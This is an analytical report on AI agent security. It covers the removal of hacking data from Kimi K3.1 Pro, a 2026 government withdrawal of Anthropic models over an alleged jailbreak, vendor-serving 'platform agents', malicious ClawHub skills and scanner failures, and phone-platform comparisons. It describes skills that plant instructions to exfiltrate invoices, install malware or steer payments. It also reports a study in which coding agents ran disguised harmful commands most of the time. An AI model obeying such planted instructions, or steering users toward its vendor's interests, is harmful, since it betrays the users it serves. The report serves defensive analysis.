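If K3 had any such weakness, it didn't last. Moonshot gave the model much more training and released it as Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this time the company deliberately removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Moonshot also trained a version with that material left in, so the effect of the removal can be measured. It tested both versions on exploiting real software flaws.

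| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so the released model is still far better at hacking than K3. General programming skill probably accounts for much of that, and a developer can't remove it without ruining the product. An attacker who finds K3.1 Pro too weak can use DeepSeek's model, which is also open and scored higher.

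Removing training material still has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because a user can't restore missing knowledge by changing a setting or rewording a request. They would have to train the model further on suitable material, which takes skill and money, though a well-funded attacker could do it. Developers have to remove the material before they publish the weights, because they can't recall copies already downloaded.

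Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. That left up to twelve days in which the company could watch how people used the model and still withdraw it if something went badly wrong. A longer delay would give a developer more time to find dangerous uses, but people who need to run the model themselves would have to wait longer.

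### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June with the order about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, but its other models kept working. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

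The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites press accounts that the warning came from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate, but the government never published its evidence.

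The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the department probably relied on export rules, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. Officials can impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. These rules fit a model's weights best, but customers of a hosted model never receive its weights. Using a model over the internet is much less clearly an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought the existing rules didn't cover it.

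This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It showed that a closed product can be recalled very quickly, which would be valuable if a model proved seriously dangerous. An OpenClaw installation with a downloaded model would have kept running regardless of the order. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help with open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

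The recall also harmed customers who had no part in the dispute. Agents that depended on Fable 5 lost their model on a Friday evening and didn't get it back for nearly three weeks. OpenClaw users could switch to another company's model, and Claude Code users could switch to an older Claude. But a business that had tested its agent only with Fable 5 would have had to use an untested replacement or go without an agent.

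Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities. The Defense Secretary, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. These facts don't prove that the order was a reprisal, but customers of a closed product now have to consider their vendor's relations with the government as well as its security. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) quotes an industry source who warned that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI for this reason.

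Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law, with clear and fair rules. The process that followed was less open. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the June order turned a supposedly voluntary testing framework into a licensing system in practice. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

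### Agents that serve the platform

A vendor can use its control against customers without a government order. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) warns that the companies that dominate search, shopping and social media, or AI companies that hope to replace them, will build "platform agents" that serve their own interests.

Suppose someone asks a vendor's agent to find and pay an electrician. The agent could favour electricians who advertise with the vendor, or send the payment through the vendor's own payment service. Search results can be biased too, but people can look further down the page, whereas someone who has handed over the whole task may never see the alternatives. The agent also learns its user's habits over the years, so switching to a competitor means starting again. The vendor can also use guardrails to block lawful actions that would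 hurt its business.

Kapoor and colleagues base this mainly on how online platforms have behaved in the past, and don't measure how often existing agents steer their users. But they also warned small companies against building agents on closed models, because the owner might change its strategy, and that warning has held up well. About a year later, Anthropic made such a change to its subscriptions, which affected people who had built their setups around OpenClaw and Claude.

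They propose "agent advocates", which would act only for the user and run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. Governments would pay for capable open models and affordable computing power, and regulators would stop platforms from blocking these agents. To make the agents accountable, each would carry a credential describing its abilities and linking it to a responsible person or company. Independent clearinghouses would process transactions between agents and watch for fraud.

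OpenClaw with a downloaded model already has much of what Kapoor and colleagues describe, but its record shows that an agent can be free of any company's influence and still obey a stranger who sends it a forged invoice. Kapoor and colleagues accept that platform companies may offer better security and more convenience, but argue that society should move as far toward agent advocates as safety allows. How far that is depends on who installs fixes and watches for attacks when no vendor does.

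They also consider whether agent advocates are feasible. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal to its user, companies that start out serving users may later find it more profitable to exploit them, and earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed. They argue that agents make decentralisation more likely to succeed, because an agent can collect posts from the networks a person's friends already use, whereas a new social network is useless until those friends join it. This works only if the existing networks give the agent access, so the proposal depends heavily on regulators.

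The hardest objection concerns people who want to do harm. Kapoor and colleagues concede that agent advocates don't solve this problem and might embolden such people. If a vendor would have suspended a fraudster who instead runs a private agent, the fraudster's victims are worse off. Kapoor and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they call their proposal, with suitable safety rules, a "pareto improvement", which means that some people gain and nobody loses. Protecting victims is hard to reconcile with protecting customers from the vendor, because the vendor catches fraud by reading its customers' data, and the same access lets it exploit them.

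Credentials and clearinghouses are meant to replace some of that protection, but a clearinghouse with the power to refuse fraudsters' agents could also refuse other people's. Kapoor and colleagues reply that clearinghouses wouldn't become new platforms, because each would do one limited job. That should reduce the temptation to exploit users, but a government could still order a clearinghouse to shut out certain agents, much as the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to shut out foreigners.

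Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a compromise in a related dispute over whether a bank or shop must let a customer's agent use the customer's account. Users and developers have little reason to invest in an agent that the platform can block at will, but agent makers have too little reason to prevent harm to other people if the platform must accept every agent. Zhang and Xu would therefore let the platform block only agents that fail certain checks, such as whether the user has authorised the agent and can revoke its access, and whether it keeps records for an audit. In their simulations this arrangement works better than either extreme, though the numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real dispute.

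Certification would be harder for an open platform to obtain and keep. OpenClaw changes quickly, and any user can modify the code after installing it. A certificate for one release would be little evidence that the next release or a modified copy met the same standard, so a bank would need a way to check which code was running. A company that hosts OpenClaw could vouch for the copies it runs, but someone who installs it at home would have trouble proving which code they were running.

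## Skills and plug-ins: who checks what an agent installs

An OpenClaw agent's behavior depends on its skills as well as its version, so a bank that could verify a customer's version would still know only part of what the agent might do. Users can install skills from strangers at any time. Attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to OpenClaw's registry, ClawHub, within weeks of its launch. ClawHub now checks every new release before listing it, but its scanners often disagree about the same skill.

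### What a skill contains

Every skill has a SKILL.md file with a name, a description and instructions in ordinary language. Scripts and reference files are optional. If the description seems relevant to the current task, the agent loads the full instructions and follows them with its own tools. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found code files in only about 10% of the 67,453 ClawHub skills it examined. ClawHub also lists plugins, which extend the OpenClaw program.

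A skill has the same access as the agent that uses it, so it can direct the invoice agent to open files or make payments.

A skill for reading invoices might tell the agent to send a copy of each one to an outside address for "validation". *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with a spreadsheet. A code scanner finds nothing wrong with the invoice skill, because it contains no code and the agent sends the file with a tool it already has. A scanner that reads the instructions may not do much better, since an honest accounting skill might also send invoices to an outside service. To tell the two apart, the scanner has to determine whether the user would expect and want the invoices sent. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites tests in which simpler scanners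 missed up to 89% of malicious skills whose harm came from written instructions or from several parts working together.

### From upload to removal

In February 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy. The account must now be 14 days old, according to the *ClawHub* page of an unofficial OpenClaw guide. Neither rule would stop an attacker who creates accounts in advance.

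Since 13 October, ClawHub has held each new version until automated checks finish. If the checks fail or find the version malicious, ClawHub doesn't publish it. Otherwise it appears in the listings with a page of audit results. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that labels such as "Pass", "Review" and "Warn" indicate how users should react, while a separate risk level describes how much power the skill has. A skill that posts to the user's accounts may get "Review" and a medium risk level even if nobody suspects its author.

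When a user installs a skill from ClawHub, OpenClaw looks up the scan result for that exact version. It blocks the installation if that version is marked malicious. If the version needs review, OpenClaw prints a summary of the findings and installs it anyway. Users can also install skills from code repositories, folders on their own computer or another skill directory called skills.sh, and ClawHub doesn't scan those skills.

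If a skill turns out to be malicious, ClawHub's moderators can hide it, block further downloads and ban its publisher. But existing copies stay on users' machines until the users uninstall them, and uninstalling may not be enough. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that some early malicious skills set up scheduled tasks that kept contacting the attackers after the user removed the skill.

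Skills published in good faith can have flaws too. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says ClawHub doesn't repair other people's skills, so anyone who finds a flaw has to report it to the publisher. Skills don't update themselves, so each user then has to install the fix by hand.

### How many malicious skills were on ClawHub

The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and reported on 1 February 2026 that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) attributes 335 of these to what looks like a single campaign. They posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and, under misspelt names, ClawHub's own program. Their instructions listed a "prerequisite" for users to install, which was malware that stole passwords.

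Later counts vary widely.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | What the source examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 | All 2,857 skills then listed |
| Antiy | 5 February | 1,184 | Every package ever uploaded, including removed ones |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | A registry that had grown to more than 10,700 skills |
| *ClawdPwned* | Early in the year | 49 | 2,556 public skills |
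| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 206 | ClawHub's own automated verdicts on 67,453 skills |

Of the three totals (341, 824 and 1,184), Antiy published the largest eleven days before Koi published 824, so they do not show steady growth. Antiy's is higher because it includes packages that ClawHub had already removed. Two of the 12 accounts involved had uploaded 90% of the packages. By 2 February, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026) had analysed 314 skills from the more active account and judged all of them malicious. Three days later, Antiy attributed 677 packages to the same account.

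Koi's running total of malicious skills more than doubled in two weeks, but the registry almost quadrupled, so the malicious share fell to about 8%. The share is lower if the total includes skills that were no longer listed.

*ClawdPwned*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, found far fewer likely malicious skills, only 49. Timing may explain much of the difference. Koi's audit would have covered 2,522 skills without the main campaign, close to the 2,556 in this study, so the researchers may have collected their data before the mass upload of 31 January or after ClawHub removed it. The study also reports that 92.4% of malicious skills exposed sensitive information, but this must describe some other group, because no whole number of skills out of 49 gives that percentage.

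Researchers also disagree about what counts as malicious. Yang, Ying and colleagues rechecked 157 skills that an earlier study had confirmed as malicious and agreed on only 95. They judged the others harmless, risky but well-meant, or too ambiguous to classify.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the damage. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports 247,000 installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency, but gives no source for either number. Download counts are unreliable too. In March, the security company Silverfort showed that anyone could inflate a skill's count without logging in, and pushed its own test skill to the top of the rankings. According to Tencent, OpenClaw agents that choose their own skills tend to pick the most downloaded ones, so inflated counts could skew their choices as well as people's.

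### What got past the screening

One of ClawHub's first defences was to hide any skill that several users had reported. The project later dropped the rule because four ordinary accounts could use it to hide any skill, including official ones. Moderators now review the reports.

In February, ClawHub also began sending every skill to VirusTotal, where a language model summarises what the skill does. ClawHub blocked skills that VirusTotal judged malicious, put warnings on suspicious ones and had every skill rescanned daily. In the announcement, OpenClaw warned that harmful instructions in plain language "won't trigger a virus signature".

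Unit 42 examined the registry between February and May and found five malicious skills that users could still download. Two posed as assistants for the financial charting service TradingView and delivered malware through the same kind of false prerequisite as the February campaign. By mid-May, ClawHub had given one of them a "Pass" and the other no verdict. A third had 22 megabytes of filler in one file, which made it too large for many scanners. The security company JFrog had publicly identified this skill in March, but it was still available two months later.

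The last two skills made money for their authors without installing malware. One gave financial advice and told the agent always to use links that paid the author a commission. It fetched its list of products from the author's website each time, so the author could change the recommendations after people had installed the skill. The other made agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the author's wallet before a new token launched, which let the author buy in first at the lowest price. ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

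Daily scans of a skill's files can't detect harmful material that arrives from elsewhere after installation. Tencent found another example, a supposed data-recovery tool that had passed ClawHub's checks but fetched material from a remote server and could run it as code. The server was no longer working, so Tencent simulated its replies to show what an attacker could have done. Tencent was also promoting its own scanner, A.I.G, which flagged the skill. ClawHub has since added A.I.G and NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, to its checks.

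The scanners also have flaws. A.I.G can't inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them. This gap now has a CVE.

### Why scanners disagree

Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. VirusTotal mainly looks for known malware, and a set of fixed rules looks for risky patterns in text and code. SkillSpector considers what the instructions ask the agent to do and how much power the skill needs. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills. Of these, 82% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 were flagged by all three.

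The table shows how often each scanner flagged skills that later received a given verdict from ClawHub.

| ClawHub's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Fixed rules | SkillSpector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% |

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the scanners check for different things. One skill openly copies the user's meeting notes to local files with the user's own login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100 and ClawHub rated it clean, and both can be right. More worrying, SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 malicious skills, so a registry using it alone would probably miss most malware. The table can't show which scanner is most accurate, because a language model with access to the scanners' results produced the verdicts, and no person checked those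 verdicts for this dataset.

Yang, Ying and colleagues measured accuracy more directly by testing six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Researchers had written many of these skills for earlier benchmarks. The best scanner in use at a registry, Cisco's skill-scanner, missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones.

Those error rates would cause more trouble on a real registry, where malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry has 50,000 skills and 150 are malicious, roughly the share in ClawHub's own verdicts. The scanner would catch about 143 of the 150, but it would also flag almost 8,900 harmless skills, so only about one flagged skill in 63 would be malicious. Blocking every flagged skill would remove nearly a fifth of the harmless ones, and if the registry only showed warnings, users would soon learn that most were false.

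This may already be happening on ClawHub, where SkillSpector recommends against installing 45.8% of skills. People who see warnings on nearly half of skills will probably pay less attention to each warning, as Claude Code users did with approval prompts.

A scanner's accuracy can also depend heavily on the language model it uses. On one set of real skills, Tencent's scanner scored 0.79 with Qwen3.6 but 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4, where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms. Some errors look fixable. Scanners often flagged any access to a password without checking whether the skill needed it, or detected a malicious instruction but rated it too mild to block. When the researchers rewrote one scanner's prompts to address such mistakes, its average score improved in eight of nine tests.

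### Other directories and the vendors' agents

ClawHub does more checking than some of its competitors. Yang, Ying and colleagues list the scanners that five public directories use.

| Directory | Security scanners |
|---|---|
| ClawHub | Its own rules, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G |
| SkillMD | Its own review, Cisco's skill-scanner and SkillSpector |
| skills.sh | Services from Gen Digital, Snyk and Socket |
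| SkillsMP | None |
| skills.rest | None |

SkillsMP lists more than four million skill files. Microsoft's GitHub has a command for publishing skills from a code repository. Arch Linux's *gh skill publish* describes checks on names, required fields and formatting, which a malicious skill with a correctly formatted description would pass.

OpenAI could disable a bad add-on for every ChatGPT Agent customer at once. The vendors of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI have less control, since these agents can use skills that never went through a vendor's directory.

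*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at Transurban, a toll-road company, find skills in public directories, get them along with code they download, or copy them from a colleague's project. They rarely review these files as carefully as they would an internal software library. Attackers can also reuse a malicious skill across agents because many agents use the same skill format. Tencent reports that Snyk, a security company, examined 3,984 skills for OpenClaw, Claude Code, Cursor and VS Code and found security problems on all four platforms.

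Vendor approval has limits even when every add-on needs it. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, which found weak vetting. Developers could also change the service behind a skill after Amazon had approved it, much as the financial-advice skill's author could change its product list. Another study raised security and privacy concerns about third-party ChatGPT plugins. Both studies concern older products, but any review that happens only once, before publication, can't catch later changes.

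### Agents rarely recognise a malicious skill

Careful review would matter less if agents noticed malicious instructions themselves. Yang, Fu and colleagues tested whether agents do, using Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, the two coding agents available throughout Transurban. They had six language models disguise each of 471 harmful commands as a routine setup step in a skill, producing 2,826 skill files. They then gave the agents ordinary tasks and recorded whether the agents tried to run the harmful command.

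Gemini CLI did so in 95.5% to 96.1% of runs, and Qwen Code in 71.6% to 74.0%. Each range reflects two ways of scoring the same runs. The agents explicitly recognised a danger in only 1.99% of all runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the harmful step or mentioned it without running it. Qwen Code sometimes declined a step because it was unrelated to the task. This may help explain why only 38.5% of the attempts to send data out succeeded against it, compared with 95.5% against Gemini CLI.

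The figures for Qwen Code are less certain. Three language models judged the runs by majority vote, and on Qwen Code they agreed with each other no more often than chance would predict. However, the final labels matched human reviewers' labels well on a sample.

The test covers only two agents, and both ran with automatic approval. A person who read every command might have stopped some of these attacks, although the commands looked like normal preparation. Every skill in the test was malicious, so the results don't measure how often users would encounter one. Gemini CLI comes from one of the largest AI companies and did worse than the other agent, so users can't rely on a well-known vendor's agent to protect them from a bad skill.

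### Open code and open registries

A platform can make its code public but restrict who can publish add-ons, or the reverse. ClawHub has public code and open publishing, but the project's moderators can still remove a skill from the registry or ban a publisher. The project has no such control over a modified copy of OpenClaw on someone's laptop.

OpenClaw also handles flaws in the ClawHub service much as a closed vendor would. Although ClawHub's code is public, OpenClaw doesn't disclose these flaws by default. It makes an exception when a flaw has affected users or requires them to act.

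Anthropic, by contrast, controls Claude Code's program, but outsiders can write skills for it. An attacker doesn't need to see or change Anthropic's code to reach users through a skill.

A company can also limit an open agent to skills the company has reviewed. OpenClaw lets administrators set a policy that checks every installation, whatever its source, and blocks it if the check doesn't respond. A company could realistically review thirty skills, but not the roughly 50,000 that ClawHub had by April. Tencent found one account that had published 955 skills in three months, probably by generating them from templates.

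## What phones show: Android and the iPhone on updates and app review

Phone companies have spent almost two decades sending fixes to users' phones and reviewing outside developers' apps, and researchers have measured how well they do both. Comparing Android with the iPhone also looks like a way to test open platforms against closed ones. Google publishes Android's core code, and any manufacturer may change it and build phones on it. Apple designs the iPhone, writes its operating system, sends out the updates and, in most countries, runs the only store from which people can install apps.

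In practice, Android is part open and part closed. Most Android phones are certified, meaning Google has approved them to carry its closed services, including its app store, Google Play. TechSpot puts the certified share at more than 95% of Android devices outside China. Manufacturers such as Samsung add their own programs, and mobile carriers may test or customise an update before their customers get it. *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (Thomas, Beresford and Rice, 2015) notes that Google also keeps the code of each new release secret until the finished version is out. Manufacturers get to see it early.

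The two systems therefore differ in much more than their code. One rich company maintains the iPhone, while hundreds of companies share responsibility for Android, and some of them sell very cheap phones. A direct comparison couldn't show which of these differences mattered. Comparing Android phones with each other is more useful because they all start from the same public code.

### Android phones with known flaws

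Thomas and colleagues collected data from 20,400 devices whose owners had installed Device Analyzer, a research app that recorded the device's Android version every day. They compared these versions with a list of 11 critical flaws that affected Android regardless of manufacturer. Each flaw could give an attacker far more control than Android is supposed to allow an app.

On average, 87.7% of the devices were insecure between July 2011 and July 2015. A device counted as insecure if it ran a version with at least one of the flaws and had received no update that might have fixed it.

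This percentage leaves out devices that the researchers classed as "maybe secure". Those devices had received an update after a flaw became known, but the researchers couldn't tell from the version number whether the update included the fix. If most of them had the fix, the true share of vulnerable devices was lower. The true share could also have been higher, because the researchers used only 11 of the 32 critical flaws in their catalogue, and their volunteers tended to have newer versions of Android than other people. The percentage also doesn't show how many phones were attacked.

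The share of insecure devices changed a good deal over the four years. Most devices became insecure in October 2011, when a flaw called zergRush became known. The share then fell for more than a year as people updated or replaced their phones. From February 2013 onward, new flaws appeared so often that most devices were always exposed to at least one. Devices received 1.26 updates a year on average, or about one every 290 days.

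Some flaws lasted much longer. In December 2012, Google released a fix for a flaw that let attackers inject code into apps through web traffic, but 25.7% of the phones that connected to Google Play were still vulnerable in June 2015. The fix was unusually awkward because both the phone and the app had to change.

### Where the updates got stuck

A fix could pass through five groups before it reached an Android phone. Android included code from 176 outside open-source projects, so a fix often started there. Google added it to a new version of Android, hardware companies supplied matching drivers, the manufacturer adapted everything to its phones, and the carrier might test the result. Thomas and colleagues counted 301 manufacturers and 1,460 carriers in their data.

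The first step alone took months. The first Android version to include a new release of the encryption library OpenSSL came out an average of 120 days after that release. For the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the average was 137 days. Not all of these releases fixed security flaws, but those that did were delayed too.

Most of the remaining delay came before users were offered the new version. Once a version appeared on one phone of a given model, half of the phones of that model had it within 30 days. Across all Android devices, a new version took 350 days to reach half of them. If users had been ignoring updates, the rollout within each model would have been slow too. Several carriers often sell the same model, so carriers probably weren't the main cause either. The researchers had too few devices to measure the carriers' effect separately, but they concluded that manufacturers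 were the main bottleneck.

They also gave each manufacturer a score out of 10:

score = 4f + 3u + 3 × 2/(1 + e^m)

Here f is the share of time a manufacturer's devices were free of the critical flaws, u is the share of its devices running the newest version it had shipped to anyone, and m is the average number of known flaws it hadn't fixed on any device. A manufacturer with no known flaws and every phone up to date would score 10. LG had the best score, 3.97, and Walton had the worst, 0.27.

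The most revealing comparison is between Google's Nexus phones and all other Android phones. Google developed the Nexus phones with manufacturers but sent updates to customers itself.

| | Nexus | All other Android devices |
|---|---|---|
| Free of the critical flaws (f) | 39% | 10% |
| On the newest version shipped (u) | 48% | 2% |
| Known flaws not fixed on any device in the group (m) | 0.56 | 0.53 |
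| Score out of 10 | 5.17 | 2.70 |

The values of m are almost the same, so for a typical flaw, at least one manufacturer had shipped a fix for non-Nexus phones about as early as Google had for Nexus phones. But few of the other phones received it. The second row exaggerates the gap because it treats hundreds of manufacturers as one, and counts a Samsung phone as outdated if a Sony phone has a newer version. The first row doesn't have this problem, and Nexus phones still did almost four times as well on it.

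Nexus phones and other Android phones both used Android's public code, so that code can't explain why the other phones were so far behind. Having one company in charge of updates probably explains much of the gap, though Nexus buyers may also have been keener to update, and some of the other phones were much cheaper. Central control wasn't enough by itself, since Nexus phones still had at least one of the flaws 61% of the time.

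Chrome and Windows show the same pattern. Google's Chrome browser, which is built mostly on public code, updates itself silently, and Thomas and colleagues cite research in which 97% of its users had the latest version within three weeks. Windows is closed, but like Android it runs on machines from many manufacturers. Microsoft could still update a Dell or HP computer without asking the manufacturer. Among Windows XP computers that contacted Microsoft's update servers, more than 90% were up to date, compared with 5% of Android devices on the latest version. The researchers warn that this comparison is unfair to Android, partly because it leaves out computers that never contacted the servers.

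Public code contributed indirectly to the delay by allowing hundreds of companies to make their own versions of Android, each of which needed its own updates. Apple avoided this by not letting anyone else build iPhones. But Google could have published the code and still controlled the updates, as it did with Nexus phones, so the delay came from how companies divided the work.

Manufacturers also had little financial incentive to keep updating phones. They had already been paid by the time a phone needed its second or third update, and buyers couldn't tell in the shop which companies would provide one. Thomas and colleagues describe this as another case of Akerlof's used-car market. Google helped pay for their study, which puts most of the blame on other companies, but they published much of their data for others to check.

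### How Google shortened the chain

Google has since removed some of these steps. In August 2015 it began publishing monthly security bulletins, which gave manufacturers a regular list of flaws to fix and customers a date to check their phones against. Project Treble, introduced with Android 8 in 2017, separated the main system from the low-level code that chipmakers supply, so a manufacturer could update one without reworking the other.

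Google also began delivering some updates without going through manufacturers. When Thomas and colleagues wrote their paper, Google was already silently updating some of its own components through Google Play Services. Since Android 10, released in 2019, it has also been able to update parts of the operating system through Play. The 87.7% figure predates most of these changes, so it isn't a reliable description of phones on sale today.

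In spring 2026, Google began installing a new system service, Android Developer Verifier, which checks whether an app comes from a developer Google has identified. F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, compared the service to a virus. In a post quoted by Holwerda (2026) in *Android is almost dead*, F-Droid complained that owners can't remove it and estimated that up to 4 billion devices running Android 8 or later had received it within a few months, which gives some idea of how far Google can now reach.

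F-Droid's estimate is rough and comes from an opponent. If it is roughly right, Google can now put a new component on phones from hundreds of manufacturers faster than an update once reached half of Android devices. Fixes for code that a manufacturer or chipmaker controls still depend on that company. As F-Droid's complaint shows, Google can use its fast central channel to deliver restrictions as easily as repairs.

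### How unwanted apps reach Android phones

Android users can install apps from Google Play, from other stores or directly from a downloaded file, which is usually called sideloading. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, examined records from 12 million devices that used a security company's antivirus app between June and September 2019. The records often showed which program had installed each app, so the researchers could trace 412.6 million installations to a store, a browser or some other source.

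In the study, an app counted as unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it. Some were malware, such as programs that steal banking passwords, but many were milder nuisances, such as programs that flood the screen with ads. Over the four months, 18.3% of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app.

The first three columns of figures below are from the study. The last column, calculated from the first two, compares how often installations from each source were unwanted, with Google Play set at 1.

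| Source | Share of all installations | Share of unwanted installations | Share of its app files that were unwanted | Risk per installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% | 1 |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% | 2.4 |
| Files the user opened by hand, mostly | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% | About 19 |
| Programs pre-installed by manufacturers and carriers | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% | About 19 |
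| Backups and copies from an old phone | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 3.1 |
| Web browsers | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 3.8% | Too few to say |

Google Play was the largest source of unwanted apps, but also one of the safest places to get an app. It accounted for 87.2% of all installations and 67.5% of unwanted ones, while other stores accounted for 5.7% and 10.4%. An installation from Play was therefore less likely than average to be unwanted, and one from another store was more likely. Play still delivered more unwanted apps than all other sources combined because it handled so many more installations.

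The danger looks different in the last two columns. Kotzias and colleagues describe other stores as about five times riskier than Play, based on the share of app files that were unwanted. That measure appears to count each file once, however many people installed it. Per installation, the difference was only about 2.4 times, perhaps because the worst apps in those stores were rarely installed. For files that users opened by hand, the difference is larger per installation, rising from 4 times to about 19. Some of those users may have known what they were installing, because antivirus programs also flag certain tools that people install on purpose.

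Unwanted rates also varied widely among the other stores. Amazon's rate was 0.7%, almost as low as Google Play's, and Vivo's was 0.9%, while an Iranian store called Bazaar had 10.5% and Huawei's store had 11.7%. How carefully a store screened its apps evidently mattered more than whether Google owned it.

Unwanted apps also came through manufacturers and carriers, the companies between Google and the customer, which complicates the view that sideloading is the main danger. Programs that these companies pre-installed on phones were responsible for 6% of unwanted installations. They installed other apps, probably because somebody paid for the advertising. Many of these pre-installed programs have special rights, so neither the owner nor an antivirus app can remove them.

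### Google's claim of 50 times more malware

Google has justified new limits on sideloading with a much larger number than any of these. In *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, Frey (2025), a Google vice president, wrote that the company had found "over 50 times more malware from internet-sideloaded sources" than in apps available through Play. Seven months later, Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) raised this to over 90 times. Neither post includes the data, the method or a definition of malware, and the second doesn't explain the increase.

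Google's claim presumably compares rates of malware. It can't compare totals if the 2019 pattern still holds, because most unwanted installations came from Play. Kotzias and colleagues' results support Google on which rate is higher, but their largest ratio is about 19, and most are between 2 and 6.

Google could have found a larger ratio for several reasons. It counted only malware, whereas Kotzias and colleagues also counted aggressive advertising, which may be more evenly spread between Play and other sources. Scams that persuade people to sideload a fake banking app may have become more common since 2019. The 2019 data also underrepresented Indonesia, one of the countries where Google started its new checks because of such scams.

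Google's method might also have produced part of the gap. Its scanners keep the malware they detect out of Play. If Google used the same scanners to count the malware in each place, it would find very little on Play, because any malware left there would be the kind they miss. An outside researcher with different tools would then get a smaller ratio. Nobody outside Google can tell whether this happened until Google publishes the analysis.

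Even if the figure of 50 is right, Play could still deliver most of the malware. If 99 of every 100 installations came from Play and the sideloaded one were 50 times as likely to be malware, Play would deliver about two-thirds of the total. According to TechSpot, F-Droid similarly objects that Play itself regularly delivers malware to its users. The rate is useful for deciding whether to sideload an app, but reducing the total harm would require work on Play as well.

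### What app review misses

Apple reviews every app before it enters the App Store, requires each one to carry an approved digital signature and forbids apps from loading new code after approval. Thomas and colleagues credit these rules, together with the system's strict access controls, for the lower level of malware on iPhones. They cite a 2011 survey and didn't measure iPhones themselves, so their claim is weak evidence about the effect of review alone.

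Researchers showed in 2013 that a determined developer could get past all of these rules. In an experiment known as Jekyll, they submitted an app that behaved well but contained flaws they had planted, and Apple approved it. They could then exploit the flaws remotely to rearrange the app's own code into something harmful, without loading any new code. Thomas and colleagues describe such attacks as relatively easy for the app's developer. Reviewers can look for harmful behaviour, but they can tell little about a developer's intentions from what looks like an ordinary programming mistake.

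Honest developers can also submit apps containing malicious code without knowing it. In 2015, the XcodeGhost attackers circulated altered copies of Xcode, the program developers use to build iPhone apps. Developers in China who used those copies added the attackers' code to their apps, and many of the apps passed Apple's review. On Google Play, malware got into CamScanner, a popular app for scanning documents. Its developers said the malware came from another company's advertising component. Kotzias and colleagues found malware from the same family, in CamScanner and other apps, on 680,000 of the devices they examined.

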